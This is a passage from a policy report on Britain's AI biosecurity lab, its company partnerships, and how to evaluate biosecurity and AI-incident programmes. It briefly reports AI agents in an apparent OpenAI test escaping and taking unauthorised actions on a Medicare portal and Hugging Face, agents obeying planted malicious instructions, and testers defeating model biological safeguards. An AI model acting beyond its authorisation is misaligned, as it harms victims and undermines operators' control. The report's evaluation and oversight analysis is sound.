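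This preparation may be the best use of AIBL's time. A team at the University of Cambridge has developed what the UK government calls the first entirely AI-designed vaccine, which is meant to protect against whole families of viruses, provisionally starting with coronaviruses. If it works in people, it could save more time than speeding up vaccine design during an emergency. However, designing a vaccine for a whole family is much easier than showing that it protects against a virus that hasn't yet appeared.

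### What the companies will provide

OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support. Anthropic's promise is less definite, because "up to" sets no minimum and some of the total may be staff time.

Basecamp Research, a London company that makes AI models for biology, will provide its models and expertise. Google DeepMind's scientists will work with AIBL on research, and Google DeepMind "will look to" provide access to its Gemini and specialised science models, which is weaker than a promise. Neither company has given a monetary value for its contribution.

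Trusted access could be more useful to AIBL than the credits, since an ordinary chatbot would refuse many of AIBL's questions. OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, isn't open to the public, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for the latest version.

### Dependence and conflicts of interest

If AIBL builds its tools around two companies' models, those companies could raise their prices once the credits run out, withdraw old models or change which questions new models will answer. The US government could also intervene, as it did over British testers' access in September. A slower surveillance system that Britain controlled would be better than one that stopped working during an outbreak because of a dispute in Washington.

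AIBL may also have to judge its supporters. Its research is supposed to cover biological risks that AI creates, so it might find that a supplier's model makes a biological attack easier. Staff who rely on that supplier for most of their computing would have a reason to soften the finding, even if nobody asked them to.

The conflict over medicines is more direct. The Cabinet Office wants AIBL to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. Google DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses AI to design medicines and would benefit from lighter rules. The MHRA will make the decisions, which is some protection, but it may have few other sources of expert advice.

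The personal links are close too. Reid quotes Anthropic's praise for the lab, given by Matt Clifford, who leads the company's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This means people on both sides of the arrangement know each other well. It doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, but it gives the public more reason to want the terms in writing.

AIBL probably could have got access to the best models without so large a partnership. Supporters of the arrangement can argue otherwise, because nobody in Britain sells an equivalent to the leading American models and the government can't build one for £100 million. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, non-profit and government-affiliated teams can apply to OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, and the company covers the cost of access for those it selects. OpenAI's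 *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, published nine days before the AIBL announcement, also offered sponsored access to eligible university laboratories. The partnership mainly gives AIBL a much larger allowance, Anthropic's technical staff and, perhaps, priority when it needs help.

So the government was right to accept the offer, but it should limit the lab's dependence on it. AIBL could publish the agreements, keep company employees off any panel that assesses their models, and set aside cash to pay for computing after the credits end. It could also check that its most important tools work with models from at least two companies and, perhaps less well, with an open model run on British computers. The advisory committee will include people from industry, so its rules on conflicts of interest will matter, but the government hasn't yet published them.

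### CEPI and the American programmes

CEPI, founded in 2017, also combines public and philanthropic money. It pays companies and universities to develop vaccines and in return asks them to make the results available to the countries that need them. AIBL will develop technology with its own staff, so the two could work together. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that CEPI is already using GPT-Rosalind in its 100 Days Mission, including against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola. That strain had no licensed vaccine when the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda became an international emergency in May 2026.

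American laboratories are adding AI to facilities they already have. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers to design and assess countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in a system that screens altered enzymes for use in treatments. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders. These early projects don't yet show that it does. Both laboratories could carry on without OpenAI, but AIBL would find that harder because it has no laboratories or supercomputers of its own yet.

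Outsiders may find the American work harder to track than the British. The UK government has published two reports on carrying out its 2023 strategy. In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, almauroni calls the US government "remarkably bad" at producing such reports.

AIBL has no equivalent of the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds the expensive later stages, including trials and factories, and buys products that have no ordinary market. By July 2020, BARDA had committed up to $955 million to developing Moderna's vaccine, before the government had bought any doses. Neither AIBL's £100 million nor the initiative's other £65 million, which also has to cover surveillance, would pay for a project of that size.

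However, BARDA's funding depends on politics. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled or scaled back 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. If AIBL designs a promising vaccine, a manufacturer will want to know who will pay for the large trial and whether that funder will still buy the vaccine when the trial ends.

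## How can anyone tell whether these programmes work?

Evaluators can measure how quickly responders act and how often a detector is wrong, but they can't directly measure whether a catastrophe has become less likely, because catastrophes are too rare to count. The UK has published a lot about what its biosecurity programmes have done but little about how much they have reduced risk.

### Why success is hard to see

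Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19. Even if it does nothing, it has a 90% chance of getting through the next five years without one. Five quiet years are therefore almost no evidence that a programme worked. A pandemic in the third year wouldn't prove that the programme had failed either, because it might have halved the risk or the number of deaths.

AI incidents happen often enough to count, but the count also depends on how many of them people notice. If AI agents cause 100 incidents in one year, people might notice 20. The next year the agents might cause only 60, while better monitoring catches 30. The official figure would rise by half even though the real number had fallen by 40%.

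Evaluators can stage incidents to separate how many occur from how many are detected. If they run 20 harmless intrusions and the defenders notice eight, the detection rate is 40%, and 30 recorded incidents suggest a true number of around 75. But with only 20 staged intrusions, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, which puts the true number between about 50 and 140.

Counts are a better guide than publicity to how common incidents are. In November 2026, a run of technology failures, including one that grounded flights across the United States, alarmed many Americans. Rob Karas of CISA said his team had compared a week of outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). That comparison depended on a year of earlier data, but CISA has not published even a baseline figure for attacks that use AI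 agents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* noted that CISA's alert of 30 November mentioned "numerous" incidents without giving a number.

Incident counts also depend on definitions. The American practices of October 2026 cover agents that take significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes an agent that obeys malicious instructions planted by an attacker. If the British unit counted those cases, it would report more incidents than the Americans even when the same things happened in both countries.

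### How long did the responses take?

Response times are more useful than counts, as long as everyone measures them between the same start and end points. The table uses the public dates of three incidents from the summer of 2026.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect:** from the first unauthorised action until the operator recognises an incident | 9 days | 44–74 days | 3 days |
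| **Notify:** from recognition until the operator tells the victim | At most 1 day | 10–40 days | Not known |
| **Contain:** from recognition until the operator has stopped every agent involved | 9 days | Not known | Within an hour |
| **Publish:** from the first unauthorised action until the operator explains what happened | 46 days | Not known; OpenAI apologised in public after 110 days | 10 days |

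The Medicare figures are ranges because OpenAI has said only that it found out in August. The public dates don't show when the agent lost access to the portal, so outsiders can't calculate the containment time. Even the nine-day figure for Hugging Face is provisional, since OpenAI was still searching its records for other incidents in October.

The lesson can depend on the starting point. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June counts as detection, its monitoring worked and its staff made the wrong decision. A manager who saw only the nine days might buy more monitoring software, even though the company first needed a better rule for stopping a test.

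Better searching can also make detection times look worse, because it turns up older incidents. In August, Anthropic found an intrusion from January, which added a delay of about seven months to its record. Evaluators should therefore group incidents by the date they began rather than the date they were found, and expect the figures for recent months to change as more incidents are discovered.

Average response times will be unreliable for a unit that handles only a few serious cases a year, so the unit could publish the time for each case instead. It should also compare these times with how fast attackers move. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. If OpenAI had contained its agents in two days instead of nine, the agents would still have had plenty of time to do damage.

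The British government already publishes one figure of this kind, the time taken to fix known weaknesses, which fell from 50 days to eight. It is a good measure because it compares performance before and after a change. But it leaves out weaknesses nobody has found, and the minister claimed only that the monitoring service had "helped" to reduce the time.

### What exercises can test

In June 2024, the US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents, a four-hour tabletop exercise in which participants talked through what they would do. CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia. The exercise covered incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems connected to it (Friedman, 2024, *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*). CISA did not reveal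 the scenario, so outsiders can't judge how well the participants did. Axios called withholding the scenario standard practice in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

Later American exercises focused on hostile states. In April 2026 the Army asked 14 technology executives how to defend its networks against an enemy that used AI to attack faster than people could respond. The general who leads Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to consider or improve, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In July members of Congress took part in a war game in which an AI agent simulated Chinese attacks on ports, railways and utilities, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

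Neither scenario resembled the cases a British response unit would mostly handle, in which a friendly company's test has escaped and the company may not know it. American officials have at least recognised the need to rehearse such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May discussed tabletop exercises on AI agent failures, and the October practices recommend drills.

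A tabletop exercise is good at exposing confusion about responsibilities. It might reveal that the NCSC and AISI each expect the other to call the developer, or that nobody has the cloud provider's out-of-hours number. It can't show whether anyone would notice a real incident, because the participants know to expect one. They will also probably cooperate more readily than a company that expects to be sued over a real incident.

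A live drill would test more. With the agreement of a developer's senior managers, the unit could release a harmless agent on a rented machine without warning the duty staff, and time how long they took to find and stop it. Repeating the drill a year later would show whether they had become faster. But the agent would do only what its designers had thought of, so the drill would not test how staff handle unexpected behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, which surprised the people running them.

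### What did Exercise Pegasus measure?

The UK has published more about the size of its largest pandemic exercise than about its results. Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was a Tier 1 exercise, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines as a national exercise involving ministers. Over three main days, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The organisers kept the details secret beforehand, which was good design because nobody could prepare the right answers.

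The UK government reported in July 2026 that Pegasus had tested a response plan for health and social care and "formally validated" the Biothreats Radar. It did not explain what standard the Radar had to meet, or whether it helped ministers make decisions sooner. Officials used the Radar again in the 2026 hantavirus outbreak, which is better evidence that people find it useful, but the government reported no measure of its effect there either.

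The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) drew on early findings from the exercise and said a full account was due in winter 2026. That account did not appear to be out by early December. Westminster Brief records that ministers had also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer.

The most specific public criticism came from a rehearsal for Pegasus called Exercise Solaris. Seventeen local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and health bodies, took part. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that the forums cited inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources as obstacles to any response. A follow-up exercise could show whether the guidance had improved.

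No exercise can reproduce the length of a real pandemic. According to the Scottish Government (2026), the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry recommended testing every stage "from the initial outbreak to multiple waves over a number of years". A three-day exercise can test whether a minister receives the right briefing, but not whether exhausted nurses will still come to work in the second winter. International exercises are shorter still. *Africa: Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization spent two days in April 2026 testing how 26 countries and territories would share information and activate their emergency staff.

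An exercise achieves little if the government doesn't act on its lessons, as the UK has already seen. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes a three-day exercise in October 2016 that simulated an influenza pandemic and identified 22 lessons. The Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that the government had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020, when a real pandemic was under way. The government did not publish the findings until later in 2020.

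After Pegasus, evaluators should count how many recommendations have been carried out and tested again. In Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026), the minister Baroness Anderson promised one major Tier 1 exercise a year, with published findings. These exercises should provide opportunities for retesting, but they will cover other emergencies too, so the next pandemic rehearsal could be several years away.

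### Measures for biosecurity

Each biosecurity activity needs its own measure.

| Activity | What to measure | What the UK had published by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Share of staged dangerous orders that suppliers fill; share of harmless orders they delay | News of a survey on the uptake of its guidance, but no error rates |
| Surveillance | Days of warning gained over the existing system; false alarms a year | Faster diagnosis for patients, but no days of warning |
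| Vaccines and treatments | Days from recognising a pathogen to having a product ready | Funding, partnerships and new facilities, but no timed rehearsal |
| Model safeguards | Effort a determined tester needs to get past them; share of legitimate questions they block | Some results from AISI's tests |

An evaluator could test a supplier's screening by placing staged orders, with official permission but without warning the staff. The test should cover the staff's decisions as well as the software. If the software flags 95% of dangerous orders and staff refuse 80% of the flagged ones, the supplier stops only 76% of dangerous orders, but a test of the software alone would give a score of 95%.

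**Surveillance.** The NHS sequencing project's faster diagnoses matter to patients in intensive care, but they don't show how much earlier the country would learn of an outbreak. To measure that, UKHSA could run the new system alongside the old one for several winters and record when each first flagged the same outbreak. If cases double every four days, an alert eight days earlier would reach officials when there were a quarter as many cases.

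**Vaccines.** The 100 Days Mission has an obvious measure, but evaluators have to agree on when to start counting. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but 323 days from the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency. For the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, the 100 days from the emergency declaration ended on 25 August 2026. Publishing how far each vaccine and treatment had got by that date would be a useful test of the mission. AIBL could also run a yearly rehearsal with an unfamiliar but harmless virus, timing one team with AIBL's tools and another without them.

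Testers should try to get past a model's safeguards as a determined attacker would, changing their approach when one fails. A filter might block 98 of 100 prepared questions and still fail within an afternoon against a persistent expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests in which its experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat the biological safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. They eventually defeated both, so the result shows that safeguards had improved but not that they were adequate.

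In a job advert for a virologist, AISI asks evaluators to explain the uncertainty in their results and the risk of false positives and false negatives. Evaluators should decide before they start how large an effect would matter and how many participants they would need to detect it, to avoid another result as inconclusive as the 2025 laboratory trial's.

### Activities completed and risk reduced

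The British government's own progress reports mostly list activities. The *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023 – June 2025* (2025) names 17 short-term commitments that the government had delivered, and officials later told bidders for research funding that they had delivered 100% of them. But two of the 17 were to scope something, and another was to develop a roadmap. These were reasonable first steps, but the government could complete all 17 without making an outbreak any less likely or less harmful.

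The second report, from July 2026, mixes activities with results. It mentions webinars for more than 570 experts, a gold medal at the Chelsea Flower Show for an exhibit on detecting plant pests, and a new laboratory that should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours once fully running. The laboratory's capacity figure is more useful because someone can test whether the laboratory reaches it.

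The clearest result came in December 2025, when the government confirmed that it had eradicated the Colorado beetle, a potato pest. Inspectors could confirm this by looking for the beetle. They can't check in the same way whether a programme has prevented a pandemic, so for human disease the government has to rely on intermediate results, such as how many days of warning a programme provides.

Loosely worded targets make it hard to judge even a programme's activities. The government had committed to expanding the NHS sequencing project from 10 hospital trusts to "up to 30". It reached 18 sites, but 11 would also have met the target. For the next year it has set a firmer target of 30 active sites, with up to 20 running all year.

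The government has a framework for monitoring the strategy's impact, and departments report progress to a central database twice a year. The July report included no results from either. The government says it can't disclose some of its work for national security reasons. That is fair, but it could publish the number of false alarms in hospital sequencing without helping an attacker.

### The break-even calculation

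Supporters of these programmes often argue that preventing a single catastrophe would cover their entire cost. If a programme costs C and provides T years of protection against a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L, it must reduce the yearly probability of that catastrophe by at least C/(L × T) to justify its cost.

The National AI Biosecurity Initiative costs £165 million. If a catastrophe would cost £100 billion and the initiative gives five years of protection, it has to lower the yearly probability of one by about 0.033 percentage points to break even (£165 million ÷ (£100 billion × 5) = 0.00033).

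| Assumed loss | Yearly reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| £8bn, the cost of the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak | 0.41 percentage points |
| £100bn | 0.033 percentage points |
| £376bn, the government's estimate of what COVID-19 cost it | 0.0088 percentage points |

The £376 billion is the closest to an official figure, but it covers only the cost to government. The full loss would be larger, so the required reduction would be even smaller. The figure also comes from one past pandemic and isn't an estimate of what an AI-assisted attack would cost.

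If the yearly risk started at 2%, researchers would need about 40 million years of records before the programme and another 40 million after it to detect a fall of 0.0088 percentage points reliably.

The break-even threshold would be the same whatever the government spent the £165 million on, because the formula doesn't include what the money buys. The argument also can't be right for every programme that uses it. With a yearly risk of 2% and a loss of £100 billion, about 60 programmes of this size could each claim to break even before their promised reductions added up to more than the total risk.

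The formula suits AIBL poorly because faster detection and better vaccines reduce the damage from an outbreak rather than the chance that one starts. At a 2% yearly risk, the expected cost of another COVID-scale pandemic over five years is £37.6 billion (0.02 × 5 × £376 billion). The initiative costs 0.44% of that, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the cost of such a pandemic by 0.44%.

This threshold is still low, and it depends on a guess about the yearly risk. But evaluators can gather evidence on whether the initiative meets it by measuring how many extra days of warning a detector gives, and epidemiologists can estimate how many infections those days would prevent. The government should then ask whether the same £165 million would achieve more if spent on, for example, sequencing samples in more hospitals.

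The cost of the National Agentic Security Unit is harder to justify. If the worst plausible incident would cost £1 billion, a £40 million unit would have to lower the annual probability of that incident by 0.8 percentage points for five years to break even. The unit would have a better case if it could show that it had shortened the smaller incidents that happen every year.

### Who checks?

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, can examine whether departments get value for money, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee can then question the officials responsible. In January 2025, the audit office went beyond listing activities and reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government IT systems.

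Oversight of the response unit would depend partly on where ministers put it. If it joined the NCSC, it would be part of GCHQ, which Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, mostly in private. GCHQ is also exempt from freedom of information requests. A unit inside AISI would answer to an ordinary department, whose select committee questions witnesses in public. If ministers choose the NCSC, they should require the unit to publish its response times.

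Because AIBL will be outside government, its funding agreement should give public auditors access to its records, including those showing how it uses the companies' credits. Its scientific advisory committee can comment on the quality of its research, but shouldn't be the only body that evaluates the lab, because it also advises it.

Independent reviewers can go into more detail than Parliament, as METR did at OpenAI, but usually only by invitation. A public inquiry can compel evidence, though it normally starts after a disaster. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended regular published reports on the country's preparedness for emergencies, and the UK Government (2025) had marked that recommendation as closed by June 2025. Closing a recommendation only records that the government completed an activity, and somebody outside government still has to read and check the reports.

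Neither new body appeared to have a published evaluation plan by early December 2026. AIBL's founding announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, sets out tasks and partners but no targets. The few public descriptions of the National Agentic Security Unit don't mention evaluation. In October the AI minister said the government wanted to ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro that his announcement had no timetable and put no obligation on AI developers.

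The government can still collect the evidence it needs if it begins before the two bodies start work. The response unit could record how long British organisations currently take to detect and contain incidents involving agents. The NHS sequencing project offers an unusually good chance to test AIBL's tools, because 12 more sites are due to join. If officials chose at random which six got the tools first, they could compare the two groups over a winter. Six sites in each group might be too few to detect a small improvement, but this would be fairer than comparing hospitals that volunteered for the tools with hospitals that didn't.
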